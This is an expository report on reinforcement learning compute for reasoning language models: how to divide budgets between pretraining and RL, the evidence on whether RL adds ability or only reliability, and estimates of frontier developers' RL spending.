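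Tillman measures from a per-task amount N, chosen so that tasks using no more than N account for 99% of the training compute. This keeps a few unusually long rollouts from distorting the comparison. Two numbers describe how well a model extrapolates. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope is the ratio of the gains beyond N to the gains predicted by the earlier trend, so a slope of 0.5 means that the model gains half as much as predicted.

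Tillman thinks that o1 and R1 probably could not extrapolate in this way, and that developers began to master this kind of extrapolation only within the past year, perhaps only in some fields. It is likely to work best where a model can recognise small steps forward, as in mathematics and computer security. Outsiders can rarely check for it because they don't know how much compute a developer used per task in training.

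If Tillman is right, RL on rollouts of moderate length can make much longer reasoning useful, without equally long rollouts in training. Each RL run would then be worth more than the o1 chart suggests. Inference compute would be worth more too, because training would no longer limit the gain from using 100 times more of it, so the exchange rate between RL and inference compute could move in either direction. METR argues that a score at one fixed level of spending is an unsatisfactory measure when returns do not level off, and suggests measuring how much each further increase in spending adds. To update Ord's estimate, a developer would have to make this measurement for several versions of the same model that differ only in how much RL they received.

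## Dividing a training budget between pretraining and RL

Ord's estimate treats pretraining and RL as alternative ways to get the same improvement, but in practice a developer uses both, because RL needs a base model to start from. If one more FLOP of RL would raise the score by more than one more FLOP of pretraining, the developer should move compute to RL. At the best split, one more FLOP would raise the score by the same amount in either stage.

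This condition gives a simple rule. Suppose that ten times more pretraining would add G_pre points to the model's score, and ten times more RL would add G_RL points. The return on one more FLOP is then proportional to G_pre / P for pretraining and G_RL / C for RL, where P and C are the amounts of compute already in each stage. The two returns are equal when C / P = G_RL / G_pre, so the best share for RL is

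G_RL / (G_pre + G_RL)

If a tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points in pretraining and 5 points in RL, a quarter of the compute should go to RL. If both gains are log-linear, putting 10% into RL instead loses only 0.8 points, and putting in 50% loses only 1.1 points.

### Why each stage makes the other more valuable

RL reinforces correct solutions that the model already produces sometimes. If a base model solves a problem in 0.1% of its attempts, only 1.6% of groups of 16 rollouts contain a correct solution. If more pretraining raises that rate to 10%, 81% of groups contain one, so the same RL compute produces about 50 times as many groups with a correct solution to reinforce. RL also makes pretraining more valuable, because it turns solutions that the base model finds occasionally into ones that the trained model finds on most attempts.

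Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested an extreme case of RL's dependence on pretraining. They trained models with 100 million parameters on artificial arithmetic problems that shared a logic but came in different settings, such as a zoo or a school. When one setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, RL failed to teach the model to solve problems in it, even though half of the RL problems used that setting. When the share was 1%, the model learned through RL to solve problems with up to 20 operations, although the pretraining examples in that setting had only two.

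### Chess as a small-scale test

Directly measuring the best split between pretraining and RL takes dozens of complete training runs, which would be far too expensive with large language models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (July 2026) therefore used chess, where small models can play reasonably well and a program can check every move.

The researchers pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict the next move in human chess games from Lichess, using up to 52 billion tokens. For the RL experiments, they used 36 checkpoints from various points in the pretraining of models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on chess puzzles with written-out lines of play, then ran GRPO for 1,000 to 5,000 steps. A rollout earned a reward only if every move matched the puzzle's solution.

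The results fit a joint law for pretraining and RL:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log10 C − 20)

R is pass@1 on puzzles of intermediate difficulty, and C is RL compute in FLOP. L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts moves in games it has not seen. N is the number of parameters, and T is the number of pretraining tokens. The last bracket is zero when C is 10^20, so f(L) is the predicted score after 10^20 FLOP of RL. The function g is the gain in score from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

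Pretraining helps in two ways. First, a lower loss raises the score at any amount of RL. On the fitted curve, reducing the loss from 0.55 to 0.50 raises the predicted score at 10^20 FLOP from 14% to 24%. Second, more pretraining tokens raise the gain from each tenfold increase in RL. Ten times as many tokens add 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points to that gain, while ten times as many parameters add 0.4 to 1.4.

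Differences between base models persisted through RL. The rank correlation between low pretraining loss and high score rose from 0.93 at 10^16 FLOP of RL to 0.99 at 10^20. The fitted ceiling of the 20-million-parameter model ranged from 12% to 47%, depending on how much pretraining it had received.

The team tested the law by leaving out one run at a time and predicting it from the others. The typical error was 1.9 percentage points. When it left out all runs of the largest model, the error rose to 4.8 points, so predictions for models larger than any in the data may be less accurate.

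To test whether the pattern extends beyond chess, the researchers pretrained a language model with about 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, mostly of mathematical text. They then ran RL on maths problems, starting from 14 checkpoints taken between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. As in chess, a lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score after RL, and the gain per tenfold increase in RL grew almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. This supports both parts of the law, but the experiment used only one model size and did not look for the best split between pretraining and RL.

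### The best share for RL

In the chess experiments, the best share of total compute for RL rose with the budget. For the 20-million-parameter model, that share rose from 5% at the low end of the measured range to 32% at the high end. With a small budget, extra pretraining helped more than starting RL early. As the budget grew, pretraining brought smaller gains, and RL became the better use of additional compute.

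These figures probably exaggerate the trend, because pretraining can improve a small model only so much, and a developer with a larger budget would normally also train a larger model. To allow for this, the team used the joint law to predict the results of about 400 splits at each of 260 budgets, for 13 model sizes. When model size can vary too, the best RL share rises more slowly with budget, from about 20% where the 50-million-parameter model is best to about 28% where the 680-million-parameter model is best.

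The exact percentages are uncertain because many splits give almost the same predicted score. At every budget, the team found a wide range of splits that came within 0.1 or 0.5 percentage points of the best one. But the whole range moved upwards as the budget grew, so the rising trend is more reliable than any single figure.

The best split also depends on how many attempts the model gets at each problem. All of these figures are for pass@1, where it gets one. For pass@16, which requires at least one correct answer in 16 attempts, RL added little to the larger chess models and sometimes made them slightly worse, partly because it made some wrong moves more likely as well as right ones. A developer that cared about pass@16 would often have done better to spend the RL compute on more pretraining.

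The best split also depends on task difficulty. Zhang and colleagues divided a fixed budget between RL and mid-training, an extra stage in which the model predicts text chosen to resemble the later RL tasks. Spending 20% of the budget on RL gave the best pass@1 on problems slightly harder than those in pretraining, while 80% worked better on much harder problems. Even on those, combining the two stages beat RL alone by 10.8%.

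### Whether RL is far less efficient than pretraining

At the best split, the next FLOP is equally valuable in both stages, but a tenfold increase in RL compute can still add much less than a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. By the rule above, if the best RL share is 20%, the pretraining increase adds four times as many points as the RL increase. The table applies the same calculation to the other shares.

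| Case | Best RL share | Gain from tenfold pretraining, relative to tenfold RL |
|---|---|---|
| 20M chess model, low end of the range | 5% | 19 times |
| 20M chess model, high end of the range | 32% | 2.1 times |
| Best model size 50M | 20% | 4 times |
| Best model size 680M | 28% | 2.6 times |
| Ord's estimate | 25% | 3 times |

The last row comes from Ord's estimate that matching a given improvement takes three times as many factors of ten of compute in RL as in pretraining. If that ratio were constant, a developer should still spend a quarter of its compute on RL at any budget. The chess results differ from his estimate mainly in that the ratio falls as the budget grows, which counts against the idea that RL carries a fixed penalty.

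If the small amount of information in each reward only multiplied the compute that RL needs by a constant, it would not change the best split, because G_RL would stay the same. The developer would get a worse model for its money, but moving compute to pretraining would not fix that. Likewise, if a FLOP of RL takes several times as many GPU-hours as a FLOP of pretraining, the best share of GPU-hours for RL stays the same but provides fewer FLOP.

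At every budget in the chess experiments, spending some compute on RL improved pass@1 more than spending the same compute on pretraining would have. This contradicts the idea that the two stages are interchangeable, with 1,000 FLOP of RL always having the same effect as one FLOP of pretraining. Only in that case would it be best to spend no compute on RL.

### The pretraining that helps RL most

In other experiments, RL results also depended on the base model, but the content of the pretraining text seemed to matter as much as the amount. For *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 models with 1 billion or 4 billion parameters. After RL, a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on 80 billion tokens of general text solved 18.0% of maths problems in one attempt. Doubling the text to 160 billion tokens gave 17.5%, and quadrupling it to 320 billion gave 20.1%, a gain of only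 about two points over the 80-billion-token model.

Under the joint law, the score after RL should rise more slowly as pretraining continues, because the model's loss falls more and more slowly. However, on some tasks outside mathematics, scores after RL fell when general pretraining went beyond 160 billion tokens, which the law does not predict.

Mathematical text was more useful. When Qi and colleagues added a stage of pretraining on mathematical text, the benefit of RL grew with the number of tokens. Without that stage, RL sometimes left the model worse than fine-tuning alone. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* compared two ways to strengthen a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on 50 billion tokens. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics, which takes about 20% more compute, substantially increased the gain from RL on competition problems. Using a 4-billion-parameter model instead,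 which takes about four times the compute, raised scores before and after RL but did not increase the gain from RL.

RL can improve performance on easy tasks after very little pretraining. In the same experiments, with only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised the 1-billion-parameter model's score on school maths problems from about 2% to 18%. But some runs that started RL between 4 billion and 10 billion tokens did not improve at all.

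A developer can get some indication of how well a base model will do after RL before paying for a long run. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* finds that base models with a higher pass@k generally score higher after RL. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) finds that, across 18 runs from two base models, runs from the same base model tended to fix the same problems, which differed between the two. The results of one existing trained model predicted these gains better than any information available before training. A short trial on the intended base model is therefore likely to be more informative than a long trial on a different one.

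### From chess models to frontier budgets

The chess percentages don't show how a leading developer should divide its budget. The main RL experiments used models with at most 680 million parameters, a vocabulary of 81 tokens, and puzzles with exactly one accepted solution. Chess also responds unusually well to extra data. In the fitted pretraining law, ten times as many tokens remove 79% of the loss caused by having too little data, compared with about 48% in a standard estimate for language models. Returns to pretraining may therefore diminish sooner in chess, which would favour RL at smaller budgets.

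Like other log-linear fits, the joint law breaks down when extrapolated far enough. Suppose a developer made the largest of the four models 1,000 times larger, used 1,000 times as many tokens and spent 10^26 FLOP on RL. The law's first term could contribute at most about 68%, because the loss cannot fall below a fixed minimum. The extra size and data would add about eight points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Since 10^26 is six tenfold increases above the reference level, RL would contribute at least another 48 points, for an impossible score of 116%. The researchers restrict their predictions to roughly the range of compute they measured.

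Another reader, commenting online on Ord's essay, argued more generally that if pretraining and RL scale differently, the best ratio between them should keep shifting in one direction as compute grows, until nearly all of it goes to one stage. The important question would then be what the best ratio is at the budgets developers will soon have, which the reader put at 10^26 to 10^29 FLOP.

Pretraining and RL can scale at different rates without the best split of compute moving toward an extreme. If both gains are log-linear, the best split stays constant as the budget grows, even if one gain is three times as large as the other. Under other formulas the split does move toward an extreme, sometimes in favor of the method that scales worse. Suppose a model's errors have two separate parts, and each tenfold increase in compute removes half of the part that pretraining can fix but only 20% of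 the part that RL can fix. For every tenfold increase in pretraining, the developer should then increase RL about 15-fold. RL eventually gets almost all the compute because it scales worse, so most of the remaining errors are in the part that RL can fix.

The reader also expected practical limits on how far the ratio could move, because each stage teaches some things that the other cannot. Each would probably keep at least 10% to 30% of the compute. Even if the best RL share were only 5% for abilities that either stage can improve, developers might spend 70% on RL to teach skills that ordinary text does not contain. If useful text runs out, which the reader expected at around 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP, the return on pretraining will fall and the best share for RL will rise, even if RL is no more efficient than before. These numbers are guesses, and the chess experiments did not test these conditions,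 since the team never ran short of games or added new kinds of task.

### Dividing the RL budget itself

After setting an RL budget, a developer must still divide it between generating rollouts, updating the model and computing rewards. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) compared such divisions at roughly equal total FLOP, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters on maths problems. When simple rules computed the rewards, the best runs of the 3-billion-parameter model used about 72% of their compute for updates. When a second model scored the reasoning step by step, the best share for updates was 44% to 45%.

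The model still needed to learn as much in the second case, but the share was lower, largely because the scoring model used part of the budget. Wilhelm and Kao based these shares on the reward during training, whereas on separate maths tests, runs with many updates often did best under both kinds of reward. The best test scores for the different reward types ranged from 69.8% to 71.4%, a spread that could be due to chance on 500 problems.

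The experiments used only two rollouts per problem and trained a small set of added parameters, so 72% is not a general target. The best division also changes with the size of the budget, as the *IsoCompute Playbook* found for the number of rollouts per problem. A developer that reuses a small run's settings in a much larger one may therefore get less from its extra RL compute than it could, and underestimate how much of the total budget should go to RL.

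## Whether more RL adds ability or only reliability

Most of the gains described so far are in pass@1. RL can raise pass@1 by teaching the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or by making it solve more often the problems it already solved occasionally. If RL adds only reliability, a follower can skip much of it, let a weaker model attempt each task many times, and keep an answer that passes a check. A very large RL budget would then provide convenience and lower running costs, but few results that others could not also get.

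### Replacing RL with repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts. In 64 independent attempts, it has about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95^64). A follower with an automatic checker can stop at the first success, which takes about 20 attempts on average. It pays roughly 20 times as much per answer as a leader whose model nearly always succeeds the first time, but doesn't pay for a large RL run.

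| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a success in 64 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96% | 59 |
| 1% | 47% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.6% | 29,956 |

This fails without a checker. At a 5% success rate, 64 attempts contain about three correct answers, and picking one at random still succeeds only 5% of the time. Taking the most common answer doesn't help if the model makes one particular mistake more often than it finds the solution. The leader also needs a checker, but only for its training tasks. Afterwards, people can use its model on tasks that nobody can check automatically, where the follower would have to read all 64 answers.

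Greater reliability can also add ability when a task has many steps. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a 50-step task about once in 70,000 attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it in about 61% of attempts. Unless the follower can check the steps one by one, repeating the whole task won't close that gap.

### Base models that catch up

The best-known evidence that RL adds only reliability comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models that other groups had trained with RL, mostly with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters, against the models they were trained from, using maths, programming and problems that include images. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, in one case by nearly 30%. The starting models caught up and then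 overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

With so many attempts, a model might reach a right answer by luck, so the team read the solutions to problems that the models rarely solved. The base model had found the right answer to 25 such school maths problems, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions was sound. The pattern was the same in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by guesswork.

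Yue and colleagues also ran their own RL training on 2,000 maths problems, with 128 problems and eight rollouts per problem in each step. Pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell steadily. With each of the six RL algorithms they tried, the trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. So even if the base model sets the limit, these runs achieved little of the possible gain in reliability. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts.

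These runs were small by later standards. One of the programming models trained for 832 steps on 12,000 problems. The team left open whether much more RL would change the result.

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProRL* that more RL does add ability. Their recipe trains for many more steps on a broader mix of tasks, and periodically resets the earlier copy of the model used in the drift penalty. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) summarise the result in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, writing that prolonged RL made some problems solvable that the base model had failed even with extensive sampling. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, since they differ in training length and task variety.

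Later experiments with ordinary recipes have mostly agreed with Yue and colleagues. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained five models with standard RL and found that pass@256 changed by an average of −0.5 points. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school maths problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. Before RL, the model could already solve all 29 within 64 samples, and its single-sample accuracy on them was 23.5%.

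One team cancelled a planned long RL run because of such a result, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026). After a shorter test run, the RL-trained model solved 19 of 30 problems in 64 attempts, while the base model solved 20. The paper warns that 30 problems are few and that the team never tried a recipe like ProRL, so the team cancelled on the assumption that a longer run would only continue the shorter run's effects.

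### Why problems drop out of reach

Pass@256 can fall during RL because most updates come from problems where it is already near 100%. If a model solves a problem once in eight rollouts, its success rate is about 1/8, so it is practically certain to succeed at least once in 256 attempts. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that training continues on such problems anyway. This extra training concentrates probability on the solutions the model already favours, and rare solutions to other problems can disappear as a result.

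They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 7,500 maths problems for 20 epochs (complete passes through the problems). The share of problems the model solved in at least seven of eight rollouts rose from 16% to 64%. On two harder benchmarks, the last 15 epochs barely improved reliability, with average pass@1 rising only from 37.3% to 37.7%, and reduced ability somewhat, with average pass@256 falling from 75.2% to 70.6%.

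During training, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but the total fell because a larger number stopped being solvable. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems with no success in eight rollouts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. GRPO learns nothing from groups in which every rollout fails, but this experiment gave each failed attempt a negative score, which pushed the model away from its usual mistakes.

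A refined version of the method raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53% to 63%, or three more problems out of 30. But it did worse than GRPO on single attempts at OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, with a pass@1 of 37.1% compared with 39.6%. Which method is better depends on whether users can check answers.

### Easy problems and hard problems

An average over a whole test can hide RL's different effects on easy and hard problems. Chess makes these effects visible because each position has few legal moves. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* tracks how RL changed the probability that a 50-million-parameter model gave to each move.

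On easy puzzles, the correct move was usually among the model's top three before RL, and RL made it more probable. On hard puzzles, RL more often than on easy ones either lifted a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three or reinforced a wrong move the model already preferred, while the correct one stayed outside the top three. Both effects could occur in the same position. In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave a wrong move about 95% probability. RL eventually put the correct move first, but a different wrong move also kept a substantial share of the probability.

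If RL only sharpened existing preferences, raising every move's old probability to the same power and rescaling should reproduce the new probabilities. After 750 steps, the best-fitting power was 1.35, and it accounted for only 17% of the change. This rules out uniform sharpening, but it does not show that the base model could never have found the moves. A follower that samples 64 times will usually sample a move with a 5% probability at least once, but if a puzzle needs two such moves in a row, both come up only about once in 400 attempts.

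Cheng and colleagues measured the effect in their two RL-trained Qwen3 models, one trained on maths and the other on maths and code, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

| Test | Pass@1, base | Pass@1, maths RL | Pass@1024, base | Pass@1024, maths RL | Pass@1024, maths and code RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (maths) | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% | 95.8% |
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% | 86.7% |
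| AIME 2025 (maths) | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| CodeContests (coding) | 19.7% | 25.8% | 63.1% | 63.7% | 60.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 36.7% | 46.0% | 100% | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% | 67.0% |

Maths RL raised pass@1 on every test in the table, but pass@1024 fell on two of the three maths tests. It fell on all three when the team trained Google's Gemma 3 on the same problems. Each AIME change in pass@1024 after maths RL comes from only two of the 30 problems, and most of those problems had just one to three correct answers in 1,024 attempts. The GPQA scores are weak evidence of ability because a model that guesses on four-option multiple-choice questions will almost always get the right answer within 16 attempts.

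The programming results include a clearer loss. The model trained on maths and code could no longer solve 22 of the 377 problems that the base model had solved, though it solved 12 that the base model had not. The base model had solved one of the lost problems in 375 of 1,024 attempts, so its success there was not rare. After RL, every program the model wrote for that problem exceeded the time limit.

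The opposite happened on BoxNet, a task in which the model plans moves that bring coloured boxes to their targets and the base model rarely succeeds. Maths training alone raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%, and for Gemma from 16% to 30%, even though Gemma's pass@1 fell. On one BoxNet problem, Gemma went from no successes in 1,024 attempts to 749. The original success rate was therefore below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence, so RL raised it at least 250-fold. A follower would have needed a lot of compute to reach this ability by sampling, whether it was absent before or merely very rare.

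The team also compared how the Qwen model solved 240 questions before and after maths RL. It used a language model to sort 16 responses per question from each version by main strategy. After RL, the average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of responses used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 responses. On one programming question, for example, the base model always compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 responses after RL used binary search, a much faster method.

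The 12.7% overstates how much was new. A strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 samples, so a second batch from the base model would also have contained some unseen strategies. Cheng and colleagues prove that changing the frequency of existing strategies is enough to make pass@k at large k rise or fall. The outcome depends mainly on problems with a success rate near 1/k. RL expands the set of solvable problems when it makes rare successes more common, and shrinks it when it makes them rarer.

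### Longer runs and harder tasks

Abdulsalam and colleagues designed an experiment that could distinguish new strategies from old ones. They pretrained a small model to apply artificial rules for replacing strings of symbols, one rule at a time. In RL, the model had to reduce a long string to a single target symbol within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying the rules one by one took too many tokens, so the model needed shortcuts that the pretraining data did not contain.

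At the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 test problems in 1,024 attempts. After RL, the model reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. For the first 5,000 iterations, RL mainly improved the use of single rules. The model then began to merge several rules into one step, and these shortcuts became more common than single rules after about 12,500 iterations. A test at 5,000 iterations would have suggested that RL only strengthens abilities the model already has.

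The team also tried sampling many attempts and fine-tuning the model on the successful ones, which takes less compute. The model improved faster than with RL at first, then levelled off. A successful attempt can contain an invalid step, which fine-tuning trains the model to repeat. RL also uses failed attempts, so it discourages steps that are more common in them than in successful ones. A follower that trains on its own checked answers may therefore get only the early gains.

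These shortcuts are still compressed versions of known rules, and the pretrained model might have solved some of the problems with more tokens. But Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar result when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. After RL, the model could find solutions within 16 attempts that the starting model rarely found in 1,024. The shortcuts it learned also worked on a type of circuit that had never required them in training.

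More steps on the same problems, by contrast, did little for the model that Chen and colleagues trained for 20 epochs. The difference probably depends on whether the training tasks still require something the model cannot do. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports an intermediate case. A model seemed to have stopped improving, but over another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, its accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% on a measure that ignores formatting. The paper calls this a modest but genuine gain in reasoning.

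A large budget also helps most on hard tasks, because they need so many rollouts to produce a useful training signal. *CoScale-RL* (Chen, Gao and Wu, 2026) estimates that a problem with a success rate of 0.1% may need 10,000 or more rollouts for a stable update, which is 625 times as many as in a group of 16. A leader could run that many for a large number of problems, which a follower could hardly do, but this is worthwhile only if the successes teach the model something it can use elsewhere.

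Anyone with access to a stronger model has a cheaper way around the problem. Cai and colleagues ran three rounds of training, and before the RL in each round they fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems at the edge of the model's ability. Average pass@256 ended 9.8 points above the base models. Because the new ability came partly from the teacher, this method helps a developer that is catching up more than one that already has the best model.

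None of these experiments came close to a frontier RL budget. On Meta's chart for Muse Spark, pass@16 rises along with pass@1. This is a sign that large-scale RL need not narrow what a model can do, although the chart covers training tasks and only 16 attempts. The smaller studies make it plausible that returns last longer when a developer keeps adding harder tasks, but nobody has published how pass@k at large k changes with RL compute for a leading model.

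### How far the gains carry over

A new ability is worth more if it extends beyond the training tasks. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model on maths with RL, after which it improved on 8 of 14 tests outside maths and got worse on 6. Its score rose from 54.3% to 66.1% on planning problems and from 29.4% to 35.3% on LiveCodeBench, but its accuracy at calling software tools fell from 30.9% to 22.7%. In one case, it made the right call, then invented further exchanges with the tool and repeated the call, so the grader marked the response as wrong.

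Gemma, trained on the same problems, improved on only 4 of the 14 tests. Its planning score fell by four points and its tool-use score rose by nine, the reverse of Qwen's results. A developer can't assume that a gain in one subject will carry over to another, or even that a pattern seen in one model will hold for another model.

Imitating a stronger model improved maths more than RL did, but it also did more damage to other abilities. Fine-tuning the Qwen model on 40,000 maths solutions from a 32-billion-parameter model raised its AIME 2024 score to 63.0%, compared with 33.1% after maths RL. But the fine-tuned model did worse than before on 10 of the 14 other tests, and its score for following instructions fell from 66.2% to 22.0%. Gemma got worse on all 14.

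*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) covers tasks that require a model to act and read the results. The researchers used RL to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts per question, the RL-trained model solved 81 of 100 such questions and the base model solved 77. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL taught the model something new, but the RL-trained model solved five questions that the base model missed and missed one that it solved, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time.

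Each model solved 84 of 100 maths problems, a type of task the training did not include. This fits Ord's prediction that RL mostly improves performance on the tasks developers choose to train. If he is right, a developer that wants broad ability from RL must pay for training tasks in each area, and a very large budget is worth most to a developer that can supply enough of those tasks.

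## What frontier developers spend on RL and what they got for it

The leading developers use far more RL compute than any of these experiments, but they usually keep the amounts secret for competitive reasons. The public figures come from disclosures, outside estimates and values read from charts without units.

### RL compute by model

The table lists the main figures in rough order of release.

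| Model | RL compute | Relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 100,000 GPU-hours | 3.75% of GPU-hours | Disclosed hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 × 10^23 FLOP | 20% | Early outside estimate |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | 140,000 GPU-hours, about 10^23 FLOP | Under 1% | Hours disclosed, FLOP estimated |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 10 times as much as o1 | – | OpenAI's chart |
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | Under 10^20 FLOP | Under 0.01% | Estimated from disclosed steps |
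| Grok 4 (xAI) | – | About 100% | xAI's chart |
| Composer 1.5 (Cursor) | – | Over 100% | Reported |
| Most Claude models of 2026 (Anthropic) | Under 10^26 FLOP, including pretraining | – | Disclosed limit |

The two DeepSeek figures are far apart. Epoch AI published the 20% figure in May 2025, based on Ege Erdil's estimate that R1's RL generated about 2 trillion tokens and cost around $1 million. DeepSeek's later disclosures about R1-Zero point to a much smaller run. Judging by how their length grew during training, R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts contained roughly 40 billion tokens, a fiftieth of Erdil's estimate. At his figure of 3 × 10^11 FLOP per token, the run took about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.4% of the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to pretrain the base model.

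The share of GPU-hours is about nine times as high as the share of FLOP because chips do fewer operations per hour when they generate text. R1 went through separate RL from R1-Zero, but it would have needed about 50 times as much RL to match the early estimate of 20%, so that estimate is probably much too high.

The FLOP figure for Llama-Nemotron Ultra may be too high as well. Epoch AI assumed that the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed, as they might in pretraining. At 10%, the run would have taken about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.1% of pretraining. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning was trained with RL for only 90 steps, each with 64 problems and 8 rollouts per problem. Both models did well on benchmarks, but their developers had first fine-tuned them on solutions written by other reasoning models.

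Spending rose quickly from this low base. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that raising RL spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to reach hundreds of millions and billions. By July, xAI's chart for Grok 4 showed RL compute roughly equal to pretraining compute. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, reportedly used more compute to post-train Composer 1.5 than its base model had needed for pretraining. Post-training can exceed pretraining without a huge budget, though, if the base model is small and needed little pretraining.

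### Anthropic's limit of 10^26 FLOP

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), some of these models advanced the frontier, and some took much less compute than that. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that McCandlish later confirmed that the figure includes RL.

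In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov suggests that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and he uses a guess of 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5. Anthropic said that an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than 10^26 FLOP and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a statement on programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2025).

A run below 10^26 FLOP can still include a lot of RL. Half of 10^26 FLOP would be about 4,000 times the RL compute used for R1-Zero. By the earlier estimate for MiniMax's M4, it would be enough to generate and train on about 120 million groups of 16 long rollouts.

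FLOP also understate what RL costs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOP into dollars with the formula

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. In their detailed method, it ranges from 15% to 35% for pretraining but only from 1% to 10% for RL. On a chip with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second that rents for $2 an hour, 5 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining costs about $110 million at 25% utilisation. The same number of FLOP in RL costs about $280 million at 10% and $560 million at 5%. Two developers could therefore report the same total FLOP but have very different bills if one did more of its training through RL.

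### Why the final run understates the budget

Developers also pay for small-scale tests, failed runs, synthetic data and models they never release. Denain and Wu compared this spending with the cost of the final runs that produced released models. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, they took research spending from stock-market filings and estimated the cost of the final runs with the formula above. The OpenAI figures come from an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

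| Company | Period | Research compute | Share for final runs | Research spending per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |

The shares are uncertain. MiniMax's depends heavily on the cost of training one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have been anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, Denain and Wu's estimate falls to about 12%, but this is too low because the research spending still includes work on Hailuo. They also measured the shares in dollars. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher.

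Final runs include pretraining, so the final RL run is an even smaller share of research compute. If RL took half of OpenAI's final-run spending in 2024, it would have been about 5% of research compute. Some of the 90% spent outside final runs went to RL experiments, but Denain and Wu's figures do not show how much. Epoch AI had warned in 2025 that RL might need many parallel experiments to find which problems and rewards work. The ScaleRL project is a small example, since its longest run used 100,000 of the project's more than 400,000 GPU-hours.

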